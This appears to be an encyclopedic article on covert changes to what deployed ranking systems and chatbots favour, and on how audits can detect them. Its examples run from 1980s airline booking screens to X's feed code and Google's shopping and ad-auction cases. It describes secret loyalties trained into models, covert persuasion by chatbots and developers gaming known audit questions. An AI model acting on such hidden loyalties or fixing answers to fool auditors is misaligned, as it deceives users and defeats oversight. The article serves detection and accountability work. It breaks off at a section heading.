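# Covert adjustment of deployed AI objectives for commercial or political ends, and how it can be detected

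## How a deployed system's objective can be changed without its users knowing

A covert adjustment is a deliberate change to what a deployed AI system favours, made without telling the people it affects. The systems concerned are search and shopping pages that rank results, recommenders that choose the posts and videos in a feed, and chatbots. Known or alleged cases range from airline booking screens in the 1980s to chatbots in 2026.

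A deployed system's objective is whatever its operator has set it up to favour. The operator can define it through a scoring formula, training, written instructions or filters. A social media feed might favour posts that people will like and reply to, and a chatbot might favour answers that users rate as helpful. The principal of an adjustment is the person, company or government whose interests it serves, and is usually not the engineer who makes the change. Often the principal is the operator itself, as when a search company practises self-preferencing, ranking its own services above rivals' for reasons other than their merit to the user. It can also be the operator's owner, an advertiser, or a government that requires companies to follow a political line in order to do business.

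### Bugs, announced policies and unintended bias

If a newspaper's posts start appearing twice as often in people's feeds, users can't tell why from the feed alone. An engineer may have mistyped a setting, the company may have announced that it would show more news, or the model that predicts which posts people like may have learned a new pattern from recent data without anyone asking for it. Someone at the company may also have secretly raised the newspaper's scores, which is the only one of these four causes that counts as a covert adjustment.

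Changes that nobody intended are common enough to matter here. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became markedly sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) recounts that OpenAI limited the damage by editing the system prompt, the standing text instructions that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation. Nobody has shown that OpenAI intended the flattery. A model can even be biased without any instructions. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested models with no system prompt and found that their own values silently shaped their answers. Adding the public system prompt of claude.ai cut the measured bias by more than half in two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, but the remaining bias was no easier to spot in the models' written reasoning.

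The definition covers deliberate, undisclosed changes whatever their motive. Around the 2020 US election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed, designed to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. The public still does not know the exact timing and effects of most of them, according to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). Many people would approve of the purpose, but the changes were still deliberate, and most of their details were undisclosed.

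### Where a change can be made

**Scoring weights.** A ranking function is the formula or model that scores items to decide the order in which users see them. The most detailed public view of a large one comes from X, formerly Twitter, which has published much of the code behind its "For You" timeline. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version of that code from the finished timeline back to its inputs. A model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each candidate post, such as a like or a reply, and the system multiplies these predictions by weights and adds up the results. The published code contains 30 weights, all with a default of zero. The real values come from a configuration system while the service is running, and they can differ between groups of users. An engineer with access to that system can therefore change how much each kind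 of engagement counts without retraining a model or releasing new code, and the change takes effect as soon as the servers load the new value. The change would appear in the company's configuration log, if it keeps one, but not in the public code.

**Boosts and filters.** After the model has scored a post, further code can multiply the score or remove the post. By default, X's code multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author and by another 0.75 if the post is a reply, so a reply from someone the viewer does not follow keeps 56.25% of its score. The 2023 versions multiplied the scores of paying accounts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 release omits those boosts or leaves them in code that no longer runs. Such code can also boost a single named account, as X's engineers reportedly did for the company's owner, Elon Musk.

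Ranking engineers and moderation staff can usually make such changes within hours. A boost for a named account leaves clearer evidence than a general weight does, because someone has to write the name down. However, outsiders rarely see a list of such names, and they may learn little from its label. Bekavac and Mayer point to files from Meta's AI agent Muse in which a "safety blocklist" includes the addresses of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. These addresses could be on the list for licensing reasons as easily as for political ones.

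Developers can also change a model's objective by changing its training data or which outputs earn a reward. This typically takes days or weeks and requires access to the training process, which few people have. It leaves records inside the company, including datasets, reward code, logs and earlier copies of the model. But the new preference can't be read directly from the finished model, which is a very large set of numbers. Researchers use the term "secret loyalty" for a trained disposition to advance one principal's interests without disclosing it. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in language models, describes what such a disposition could look like in use. A model might recommend affiliated products, add a decoy option that makes another choice look better, frame political questions selectively, or leave out alternatives.

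A chatbot's **system prompt** is a set of instructions written in ordinary text. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this makes it much faster to change than a trained model, since an edit takes effect at once. Most companies keep the prompt secret, and many tell the model not to reveal it. The paper also explains that a prompt may have several layers, because the company that develops a model writes one set of instructions and the business that builds a product on it adds another, often without seeing the first. In some supply chains, nobody is well placed to know the complete text. An employee at either firm could slant the answers without users seeing the edit. Where a company publishes its prompts in a public repository, the revision history is unusually good evidence of changes, as it was when xAI rewrote the instructions of its chatbot Grok several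 times in one week of July 2025.

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. Whoever runs the search step can favour or exclude sites by editing a list or an index, with effect from the next query. Readers can see which sources an answer cites, but not which ones the operator excluded. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) compared four chatbots' answers to 2,208 requests for cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali with a census of 4,776 venues. The chatbots never recommended 85.6% of them. Venues with many reviews or their own website were more likely to be recommended. Star rating had no detectable association with whether a venue was recommended, only with its rank among those that were. These are correlations, and Norly, the company that ran and funded the study, discloses a commercial interest in the subject. Still, a small change in which pages a chatbot reads could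 plausibly affect its answers more than any change in how it judges those pages.

### A worked example

Suppose a feed ranks three posts by a score equal to the predicted probability of a like plus five times the predicted probability of a reply. One post comes from a newspaper, the *Courier*, whose scores someone has secretly multiplied by 1.5.

| Post | Like | Reply | Honest score | Score with hidden multiplier |
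|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling club | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Friend's photo | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| *Courier* article | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The multiplier moves the article from last place to first. The user sees a newspaper article at the top of the feed, which is nothing unusual. Without the multiplier, the article would also have scored 0.45 if the model had predicted a reply probability of 0.06, and the feed would have looked identical. The user therefore can't tell from the feed whether the *Courier* article ranks first because of the multiplier or because people are likely to reply to it.

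The boost also has uneven effects. The article needs a multiplier above 1.33 to overtake the cycling club. With 1.25, it scores only 0.375 and comes second, so an observer who records just the top slot notices nothing. The top slot also stays the same when the *Courier* would have come first anyway, or when it scores too low for a 50% boost to put it first. Across many feeds, a 50% boost to a source's scores may therefore raise its share of top slots by a few percentage points.

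### Why outsiders struggle to see it

Feeds are personal, so a user has no standard copy to compare with their own. People are also poor at spotting a manipulated ranking when the rest of it looks competent. For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues ran workshops at the University of Glasgow in which 21 participants searched Wikipedia for "Tylenol". The researchers had planted keywords in an unrelated biography to lift it from 17th place into the top five. Although the participants had come to audit search results, they accepted the ranking at first and doubted it only after facilitators had prompted them several times to look closer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) likewise found that chatbots that covertly steered shoppers influenced far more people than noticed the steering.

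Comparing many users' feeds is of limited use for detecting a covert change, because companies constantly run tests that give different groups different settings. Two similar accounts can therefore see different things without any favouritism. The system's normal behaviour also changes over time. In March 2023 Musk said that X would update its algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours". By the time of Bekavac and Mayer's audit, the repository they examined had received two substantive updates since its first release.

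Platforms keep no public register of such changes, which has caused problems even for professional researchers. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, compared Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one around the 2020 election. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. Their paper did not report the 63 temporary break-glass changes to the algorithmic feed, which served as the point of comparison. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the reported difference, though the periods do not match exactly and the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently. A company could at least make later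 edits to its records detectable by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint of a file that lets others check that the file has not been changed.

Users' behavior also changes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had moved from a chronological to an algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts was then 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds, where no algorithm chooses the posts. The algorithm's effect can therefore persist after users switch back to a chronological feed. An election or a war can also change what people click on while the objective stays the same.

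#### The sample size problem

Suppose an auditor suspects that a company has favoured a source, and that the source's share of top slots has gone from 30% to 33%. The auditor wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of catching a real change of this size. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of observations needed in each period:

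n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) ÷ (0.33 − 0.30)² ≈ 3,755

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small changes take many more observations to detect. A rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 observations per period, while a rise from 30% to 31% would take more than 33,000.

The formula assumes independent observations, but slots in one person's feed are not independent. If the auditor records 50 slots per account and the correlation between slots in the same feed is a modest 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 5.9, to about 22,000 slots from some 440 accounts in each period. An auditor who does not know which source to suspect may also have to test many of them, and testing 100 sources at the 5% level will produce about five false alarms even if the company has changed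 nothing.

Data from the earlier period is harder to get, because auditors can't go back and collect 3,755 observations from before a change they did not expect. Auditors who measure continuously can look for a structural break, a date when the statistical behaviour of their measurements changes abruptly, but a company that phased in a boost slowly would blur the break.

Chatbots are easier to audit in this respect, since an auditor can ask them the same question thousands of times. Their answers vary from run to run, however, so the auditor has to measure this variation first. When Pitenin repeated the Bali questions after two weeks, the new answers differed from the old ones about as much as answers collected on the same day had differed from each other. Comparing one screenshot from each date would have wrongly suggested that the system had changed.

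### Kinds of audit

Audits differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds code, model weights, training data or internal records. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "white-box" more narrowly, for access to a model's inner workings, and call access to code, data and documents "outside-the-box". Nearly all published work on platforms is black-box. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found only one that inspected source code.

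In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts pose as users and record what the system shows them. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) notes that researchers like the method because they control every variable and have few people to recruit and pay. Its weakness is that a script does not behave like a person. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) tries to make the accounts more realistic by having a language model run them, each with a persona drawn from survey data. The language model has biases, but these should cancel out when the researchers compare each persona only with itself.

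Auditors can avoid using artificial users by collecting data donated by real ones. Volunteers share what a platform has shown them, often through a browser extension or a tool such as DataSkop, which AlgorithmWatch developed with partners. These data are sensitive because they come from real people, and *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that auditors often cannot collect everything they would need to explain a recommendation. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

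A field experiment randomly assigns real users to different versions of a system, which makes it the best of these methods for showing cause and effect. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without X's involvement, and 4,965 completed the study. Several hundred also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts of both feeds, so the researchers could connect changes in opinion to what the algorithm promoted. The sample was still too small to test reliably whether the effects differed between groups of users. The researchers also acknowledge that X could have changed the algorithm during the study without their knowing.

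Researchers disagree about how much black-box evidence is worth. Casper and colleagues argue that it depends heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks of, that it cannot separate a model's effects from those of the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the test can fix the answers to the test questions and change nothing else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum any audit needs, because it yields evidence about the particular system in use, and says the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee seems too strong when a company can recognise its auditors or put them in a separate test group. The paper's underlying point still holds, because an outsider with only white-box evidence, such as published code, cannot confirm that it is the code that runs.

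In the code X released, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running code depends on something X did not publish, including the ranking models and the values of the weights. They also found 36 references to settings in leftover 2023 code that the timeline no longer uses. A less careful reader might have reported these settings as still in use.

### Showing an effect and showing intent

An audit of a suspected covert adjustment has to determine whether the system's behaviour changed and, separately, whether someone intended the change. Good evidence on one question can be of little use in answering the other.

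The experiment on X compared two feeds in the same summer and found that the algorithmic one promoted conservative content. This shows an effect of the algorithm but does not establish that the algorithm had changed. A tilt under Musk's ownership is also weak evidence that Musk ordered it because, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, an earlier study found that the feed algorithm prioritised right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, under different owners.

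Finding the component responsible for a change does not show whether anyone intended it. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a recommender with nine parallel routes for finding candidate items, then tried to identify which of its controls caused a given item to appear or not. Switching off one control at a time identified at most 7.45% of the responsible controls, because the others compensated. Their method, which tests combinations of controls, did far better with complete access to a small system, but they state that its result gives no evidence about intent.

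A deliberate adjustment can also have almost no effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers added a single undisclosed instruction to a chatbot that people used in everyday life, and the users' political views barely changed. An auditor who surveyed those users would have found almost no sign of the instruction. The paper suggests that regularly asking the chatbot the same questions might have revealed it, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes.

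Evidence of intent mostly comes from people and records, such as an internal message, a witness, a dated edit to a prompt, or a line of code that names an account. Even an explicit record can be inconclusive. In X's published code, Bekavac and Mayer found a label for each post's political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. A programmer's comment beside it reads "used only for metrics tracking", and nothing in the published code contradicts this. But X's unpublished services could use the label too, and outsiders cannot tell whether any do.

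## Airline booking screens and the first rule against display bias

In 1976 United Air Lines announced that it would offer travel agents Apollo, its computer reservation system, and American Airlines soon followed with Sabre. Until then, agents had searched a printed timetable, looked up the fare in other volumes and telephoned the airline for a seat. With a terminal, they could compare the flights of many airlines, book one and print the ticket. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, stated in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 1984) that by 1983 agencies with terminals produced about 90% of the airline revenue that came through travel agents. Agencies on Sabre accounted for 43% of all agency revenue and those on Apollo for 27%. In Dallas–Fort Worth, Sabre's share was 88%.

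Both airlines programmed their systems to favour their own flights in the rankings, a practice known as self-preferencing. Google's competitors accused it of the same practice much later.

### How the screens ranked flights

An agent typed in a route and a time, and the system listed flights from best score to worst. The Seventh Circuit explained the simplest form of bias with an invented example in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a ruling on the Board's eventual rule. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00, and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. If Apollo adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flights, it treats the noon departure as 30 minutes off the requested time and lists United's flight first because it is only 25 minutes off.

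The screen still showed the true departure times, so an alert agent could see that Frontier's flight was closer to noon. But each screen had room for only eight flights, and a large enough penalty could push a convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent might never open. The Board cited internal documents from American and TWA as evidence that the chance of a sale fell with each line and each screen. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) report in *Auditing Algorithms* that American's employees, who called their work on the display "screen science", had learned that agents tended to choose the first flight listed even when it was not the best one.

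Anyone who sees the code will recognise a penalty attached to a rival's name, but a booking system's owner can get much of the same effect from criteria that apply to every airline if it picks ones that suit its own flights. Suppose a system gives an itinerary one point for each minute between the requested and actual departure, one for each minute of travel, 60 for a connection and 90 for a change of airline, and lists the lowest scores first. A traveller asks to leave at noon. The owner's itinerary leaves at 12:40, takes 300 minutes and includes a connection between two of its own flights, so it scores 40 + 300 + 60 = 400. Two smaller airlines together offer a connection that leaves at noon and takes 280 minutes. The penalty for changing airline raises that itinerary's score from 340 to 430, which moves it from first place to second.

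Some penalty is reasonable, because travellers who change airline run a higher risk of lost bags and missed connections. In this example, though, any penalty above 60 points reverses the order, and a large airline with its own hub can offer same-airline connections on many more routes than a small one. Even an outsider who knew the formula would have to work out how much travellers dislike changing airline before calling the 90-point penalty unfair.

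The choice of connecting cities raised a similar problem. For each route, the systems built connections through only a limited number of cities. The Board worried that a system's owner might consider only the five or ten largest hubs. That rule sounds objective, but it would have left out connections through the smaller cities where some airlines were developing hubs as alternatives to Denver, Atlanta and Chicago. American accused Delta of biasing its system through its choice of connecting cities while marketing it as unbiased.

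### What investigators found

According to Sandvig and colleagues, travel agents and competitors noticed that the first flight on a Sabre screen was often an American Airlines flight that was much slower and more expensive than the alternatives. Congress asked the Civil Aeronautics Board to investigate in 1982, and in August 1983 the Board ordered the booking systems' owners to hand over internal information. The Justice Department ran its own inquiry.

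The documents are unusually good evidence of intent. The Board's notice in the Federal Register describes several studies, commissioned by United, which found that travel agents tolerated a good deal of bias and did little to get round it. The studies recommended more bias, in subtler forms. In August 1981 United started a project called "Parametric Merchandising" to vary the bias by route and competitor and keep changing it, so that agents would find it harder to detect. American increased its bias several times in ways that minimised detection, and TWA increased its bias on direct flights twelvefold after introducing it. System owners also let airlines that did not compete much with them become "co-hosts", which paid fees and helped to market the system in return for a favourable display.

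The effect of display bias on bookings is harder to measure. American's internal estimates of the extra ticket revenue that Sabre brought it in 1980 ranged from $78.5 million to $150 million. United estimated that Apollo brought it more than $160 million in 1983. Airlines often assumed that 80% of such revenue was pre-tax profit, since a flight costs almost as much to operate empty as full. But these estimates include revenue gained for reasons other than ranking. The Board acknowledged that agents also felt goodwill towards the airline that supplied their system and trusted its seat information more, because the owner's seat records were more reliable than messages relayed from other airlines.

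United's sales forecasts give a rough idea of how much a rival's display mattered. United expected that installing Apollo would raise its revenue from an agency by 5% if the agency had no computer, and by 10% if it was switching from Sabre. Part of the difference may come from removing a screen that favoured American, though the two groups of agencies differed in other ways.

The systems also gave their owners leverage over rivals. According to correspondence that the Justice Department collected, Air Florida apparently felt obliged to promise United notice before entering any new market, and Jet America apparently promised not to be a "low cost" airline.

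### The owners' defence

Robert Crandall, American's president, defended the preference openly. He told Congress that favourable display of American's flights, and the market share it won, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating Sabre. Sandvig and colleagues quote this testimony from a 1996 history of the industry. American estimated that it had spent $160 million developing Sabre, and United claimed to have spent as much as $500 million on Apollo. Both airlines priced their terminals low to win over agents and counted on extra ticket sales to recover the money. Crandall had a point about the incentive to invest, but that incentive does not explain why the owners made the bias harder to detect.

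The adjustment was still covert, despite his candour. The Board found that the owners had encouraged agents to believe that the systems displayed information objectively and listed the best flights first. Travellers relied on agents for neutral advice and usually did not know that the screen favoured any airline.

United opposed regulation more broadly, arguing that travel agents were only one way to sell tickets, that a company with less than about 60% of a market could not dominate it, and that the Board could not act on accusations about past conduct without a trial-type hearing. The Board replied that most airlines could not replace agents with their own sales offices at a comparable cost, and that in several cities one system's share was above 60% anyway. It also said that it was making rules for the future, not deciding whether anyone had broken the law, so the owners' documents never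 went through cross-examination in this proceeding. The appeal court upheld the rule in 1985.

### The 1984 rule

The Board issued its final rule in July 1984, and it took effect that November. Its central provision barred airlines that owned booking systems from using a carrier's identity to order flights in integrated displays, the screens that combine the flights of different airlines. The Board did not prescribe a format because it doubted that it could pick the one that served travellers best, so owners could still choose their own criteria. The rule also required owners to charge other airlines non-discriminatory booking fees and to share the booking data their systems generated.

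The Board's March proposal would have required system owners to disclose to participating airlines their criteria for ranking flights and choosing connecting cities. The codified text that Sandvig and colleagues quote went further, entitling "any person upon request" to the current criteria, the weight of each one and the specifications programmers used to build the algorithm. X's published code, by contrast, leaves out the real weights.

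Some deliberate bias evidently remained after the ban. In March 1985, four months after the ban took effect, Dole (1985) announced in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole on Computerized Reservation Systems* that United, American and TWA were "voluntarily" removing any deliberate bias from their integrated displays.

In 1986 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the rules had reduced the owners' extra ticket revenue, which suggests that bias had produced a real part of it. To comply with the ban on discriminatory fees, United and American each set a uniform booking fee, which lowered charges for some airlines but raised them for others by as much as 264% on Apollo and 600% on Sabre. Republic Airlines challenged the pricing rule in court because its charges had gone up. In 1988 testimony, the GAO concluded that airline-owned systems were earning more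 than a competitive market would allow and were raising their rivals' costs. The owners could still use their market power through fees, though rivals could at least see those fees on their bills.

Other advantages survived because they did not depend on the order of flights. A booking system shared hardware and software with its owner's internal reservation system, so agents could often book the owner's flights more easily and reliably than other airlines' flights. The GAO called this "architectural bias" and noted that it was harder to observe.

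Neutral-looking criteria remained a problem. Thirteen years after the original rule, the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) required each system to offer at least one display that did not put all same-airline connections ahead of connections between airlines. The department, which had taken over from the Board, also considered a change in how Apollo showed single-plane flights. According to the Federal Register (1997), critics said the change helped the owners of Galileo, the company that by then ran Apollo.

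The ban still let system owners bias their displays against certain foreign airlines. According to a July 1988 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, American Airlines had adjusted Sabre to remove any bias against British Airways after the two settled a dispute out of court.

### Repeal in America and the European code

The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of the rules on 31 January 2004 and the ban on display bias six months later. The department's main reason was that American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, so a system no longer had an airline parent to favour. Airlines were also selling more tickets through their own websites, which made them less dependent on the systems. The department kept the bias ban for the extra six months because it thought systems might otherwise start biasing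 their displays immediately, perhaps by selling the better positions, which would let anyone willing to pay influence the displays as airline owners once had. In its advice, the Department of Justice had assumed that the airlines' exit from ownership was permanent, and it wanted close scrutiny of any attempt to return.

The U.S. Department of Transportation later adopted a milder rule. Its *Electronic Airline Information Systems* regulation prohibits undisclosed display bias and sets minimum disclosures for biased displays, whereas the 1984 rule had banned the use of airline identity in ranking even if the owner disclosed it.

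The European Union kept its own code. The current version, Regulation 80/2009, entered into force on 29 March 2009, according to the legislative database Parltrack. Like the American rule, it bars ranking criteria that relate directly or indirectly to an airline's identity. It also fixes the order of the main display, which the Board had declined to do. Unless an agent ranks options by fare, nonstop flights come first, ordered by departure time, and all other options follow, ordered by total journey time. This leaves a system's owner little room to choose ranking penalties that serve its own interests, but the order will not suit every traveller.

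In May 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation on booking across modes of transport that would repeal the 2009 code and carry over updated versions of its provisions. The European Parliament's *Multimodal booking* summary describes the platforms that serve travel agents as the successors to the old reservation systems. The proposal had reached first reading by June 2026, according to the legislative tracker mino.law (2026). The 2009 code applies until lawmakers adopt the proposal.

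### From booking screens to algorithm audits

Sandvig and colleagues use Sabre to argue that outsiders should examine the algorithms of internet platforms. They turn Crandall's testimony into a general question, "Crandall's complaint": why would a company build and run an expensive algorithm if it couldn't bias it in its own favour? They suggest assuming at the outset that any important algorithm may be rigged. Satisfied users are weak evidence against rigging, because an algorithm can favour its owner and still serve its users tolerably well. For example, a traveller who reached New York on a slightly later United flight had no reason to complain.

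They doubt, however, that the airline remedy of publishing the algorithm would work for modern platforms. Spammers could exploit the published details, so Reddit, a discussion site that had released most of its code, kept part of its voting system secret. Expert programmers argued in public about what even the released part did. A platform's output also depends on each user's data, so a harmful pattern may appear only when the code runs on particular data.

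Sandvig and colleagues look to the audit studies that US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical audit study, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names and compare the replies. An auditor of Sabre could similarly have entered hundreds of routes and counted how often a slower, more expensive American Airlines flight appeared first. That would have measured the bias without American's help, but it would not have uncovered an internal plan like United's, which came out because the Board could demand documents.

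Sandvig and colleagues discuss five audit designs and prefer the one in which researchers recruit many people online to run searches and save the results. Automated accounts would be cheaper, but Sandvig's group feared that using them could break American computer-misuse law, while paying people to run the same searches probably would not.

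## Google's comparison shopping results and advertising auctions

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service in search results. Airlines had earlier favoured their own flights on booking screens, but Google did so without penalising any rival by name. In August 2024 a US judge found that Google had also raised the price of search ads through changes to its auctions that it rarely announced. Competitors and advertisers had suspected both practices, but the findings rested largely on internal records that Google had to hand over.

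### How Google treated comparison sites

A comparison site shows what different shops charge for a product and usually earns money when a visitor clicks through to a shop. It therefore needs a steady supply of visitors, and many of them come from search engines. Google entered this business in Europe in 2004 with Froogle, which did poorly against established rivals. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release that announced the fine, quotes the sentence "Froogle simply doesn't work" from a 2006 internal Google document. Google renamed the service Google Product Search in 2008 and Google Shopping in 2013.

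The practice that the Commission punished began in Germany and the UK in January 2008 and had reached 13 countries by November 2013. Google ranked rival comparison sites with the same general algorithms as other web pages. It also applied demotion algorithms, which push down sites with particular characteristics. Comparison sites were prone to demotion by at least two of these, first applied in 2004 and 2011, according to the Commission's fact sheet, which EUbusiness republished. The 2011 algorithm, known as Panda, targeted sites with little original content. Comparison sites consist largely of product names, pictures and prices supplied by shops, so they could fit that description even if shoppers found them useful.

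Google showed any offers for running shoes from its own comparison shopping service at or near the top of the page, in a box with pictures and prices. These offers did not go through the general ranking algorithms, so the demotion algorithms could not affect them, even though Google's service also consisted mostly of material from shops.

The Commission objected that Google, which dominated general search, demoted rivals under criteria that did not apply to its own service, and gave only its own service the box. It did not object to the demotions or the box as such. A search engine may have good reason to demote pages of copied text, and many shoppers like to see pictures and prices.

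Anyone could see Google's shopping box, and Google had publicly announced the Panda algorithm. But users could not tell from the page that Google's offers had skipped the ranking process that rival sites went through. Someone who read the code of the demotion algorithms might also have missed this, because the advantage came from applying them to rival sites but not to Google's own offers.

### The Commission's evidence

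Foundem, a small British comparison site, noticed in 2006 that it had almost vanished from Google's results while still ranking well on other search engines. It complained to the European Commission in 2009. Comparing search engines was a sensible test, but it could not establish whether Google had demoted the site for commercial reasons, because search engines can legitimately differ in how they rate a site's quality.

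The Commission had much more data than outside auditors, who often struggle to collect a few thousand comparable observations. It obtained 5.2 terabytes of actual search results from Google, covering about 1.7 billion queries, as well as internal documents and traffic figures, and it sent questionnaires to several hundred companies. With this evidence, it could establish that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on page four of Google's results.

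Few people look as far as page four of Google's search results. On desktop computers, the ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on general search results, and the top result alone received about 35%. The first result on page two received about 1%. Relevance could explain these figures, since a good search engine puts the most relevant results first, so the Commission also relied on evidence about what happens when a result moves. Moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Its relevance had not changed, so its position must explain the loss. The Commission's press release gives no equivalent figure for a move to page four, but the loss there can hardly have been smaller.

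After the practice began, traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the UK, 35-fold in Germany and 14-fold in Italy. These figures are harder to interpret because growth from a small base produces large multiples, and the Italian period started more than three years after the other two. Google's service would also presumably have gained some visitors without special treatment. The rivals' losses are better evidence because they were abrupt. After demotions, traffic to certain rival sites fell by 85% in the UK, by up to 92% in Germany and by 80% in France, and the Commission concluded that other factors could not explain these drops. Some of the sites later recovered part of their traffic, but none recovered fully.

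### Google's defence and the courts' answers

Google argued that it had designed its results page to serve users better. It said shoppers usually preferred links that took them straight to a product over links to another site where they would have to repeat the search. It also argued that comparison sites had lost visitors to Amazon and other online marketplaces. Both points are plausible and help to justify showing a box of products, but they do not justify reserving it for Google's own service.

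The General Court, the EU's lower court, largely upheld the decision in November 2021. It accepted that the demotion algorithms and the box could each be improvements, but held that this did not justify treating Google's service and its rivals differently. It also found that Google had not shown efficiency gains large enough to outweigh the harm to competition. However, the court annulled the finding of an infringement in the market for general search, because the Commission had not shown even potential harm to competition there. It left the fine unchanged.

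Project DISCO's *The Google Shopping Decision* objected that the Commission had no evidence of "a deliberate, targeted demotion of individual competitors", only of general criteria that happened to demote comparison sites. Project DISCO belongs to a trade association whose members include Google, but the objection is fair, though limited. Google deliberately exempted its own service from those criteria, and the case did not require proof that it wrote Panda to hurt Foundem. When the General Court reassessed the fine, it treated the conduct as intentional rather than negligent.

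The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) announced that the EU's highest court had dismissed Google's last appeal on 10 September 2024, ending the case. Mondaq's *The CJEU Confirms Google Shopping* explains that the court found Google's conduct in this case discriminatory, but held that favouring one's own service does not, as a general rule, depart from fair competition.

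The Commission had ordered equal treatment in 2017 and let Google decide how to provide it. Google opened the box to rivals by auctioning the places in it, with Google Shopping as one of the bidders. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a close reading of a later Commission decision, describes how the auction works. A shop cannot bid itself, so it has to give its products to a comparison service and pay it to bid. Almost all the resulting ads lead to the shop, and ads that lead to a comparison site fill an insignificant fraction of the places. The remedy therefore gave rivals business as advertising intermediaries but brought few shoppers to their sites. According to PPC Land, a Stockholm court has since awarded Klarna Technologies damages for the harm to comparison shopping, in a ruling that cost Google £950 million.

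### How Google raised the price of search ads

Most of Google's revenue comes from advertising, including the text ads that appear with search results. Google sells these in an auction that runs each time someone searches. In simplified form, each advertiser states the most it will pay for a click, and Google scores the ad by multiplying this bid by the predicted probability of a click. The ad with the highest score gets the top position. The winner pays only the lowest price per click that would still have beaten the runner-up, rather than its full bid.

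Suppose shop A bids $4 and has a predicted click rate of 10%, which gives it a score of 0.40. Shop B bids $3 and has a rate of 8%, for a score of 0.24. Shop A wins and pays 0.24 ÷ 0.10 = $2.40 per click. Google then changes a setting so that the auction treats B's click rate as 9%. B's score rises to 0.27, and A pays $2.70, or 12.5% more, although the ads appear in the same order and neither shop has changed its bid. Shop A can see that its clicks cost more, but it can't tell from the price alone whether Google changed a setting or B raised its bid to about $3.38.

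Witnesses and internal documents at the US government's antitrust trial against Google, which began in September 2023, described several such adjustments. Google called the one in this example "squashing". Google also sometimes swapped the top two ads at random when their scores were close, so advertisers had to outbid the runner-up by a wider margin to be sure of the top position. Another setting raised the price of larger ads with extra features, such as additional links.

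Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's ad products, testified that changes to the auction had raised prices by about 5% for a typical advertiser and perhaps by 10% for some queries. Michael Whinston, an MIT economist who testified for the government, estimated that one change, which inflated the runner-up's score, raised prices by 15%. These figures cover particular changes, not the total increase over the years. AdExchanger's *Noteworthy Nuggets From The 286-Page Search Antitrust Ruling Against Google* puts Google's advertising revenue at nearly $47 billion in 2014 and more than $146 billion in 2021, but this growth doesn't measure the total price increase either, because the number of searches also grew.

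Dischler also said that Google tended not to tell advertisers about such changes. Advertisers could see their average price per click, but not the runner-up's score or the auction's settings, so they could easily attribute a rise of a few percent to competition. To test that explanation, they would have needed their competitors' bids, which only Google knew.

A Justice Department slide from *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes the judge's finding that Google's text ads had become worse in two ways. Reports on which searches triggered an advertiser's ads contained less information, and advertisers could no longer opt out of keyword matching, in which Google shows an ad for searches it considers similar to the words the advertiser chose. Both changes would have made it harder for advertisers to work out why their costs had risen.

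### The August 2024 ruling

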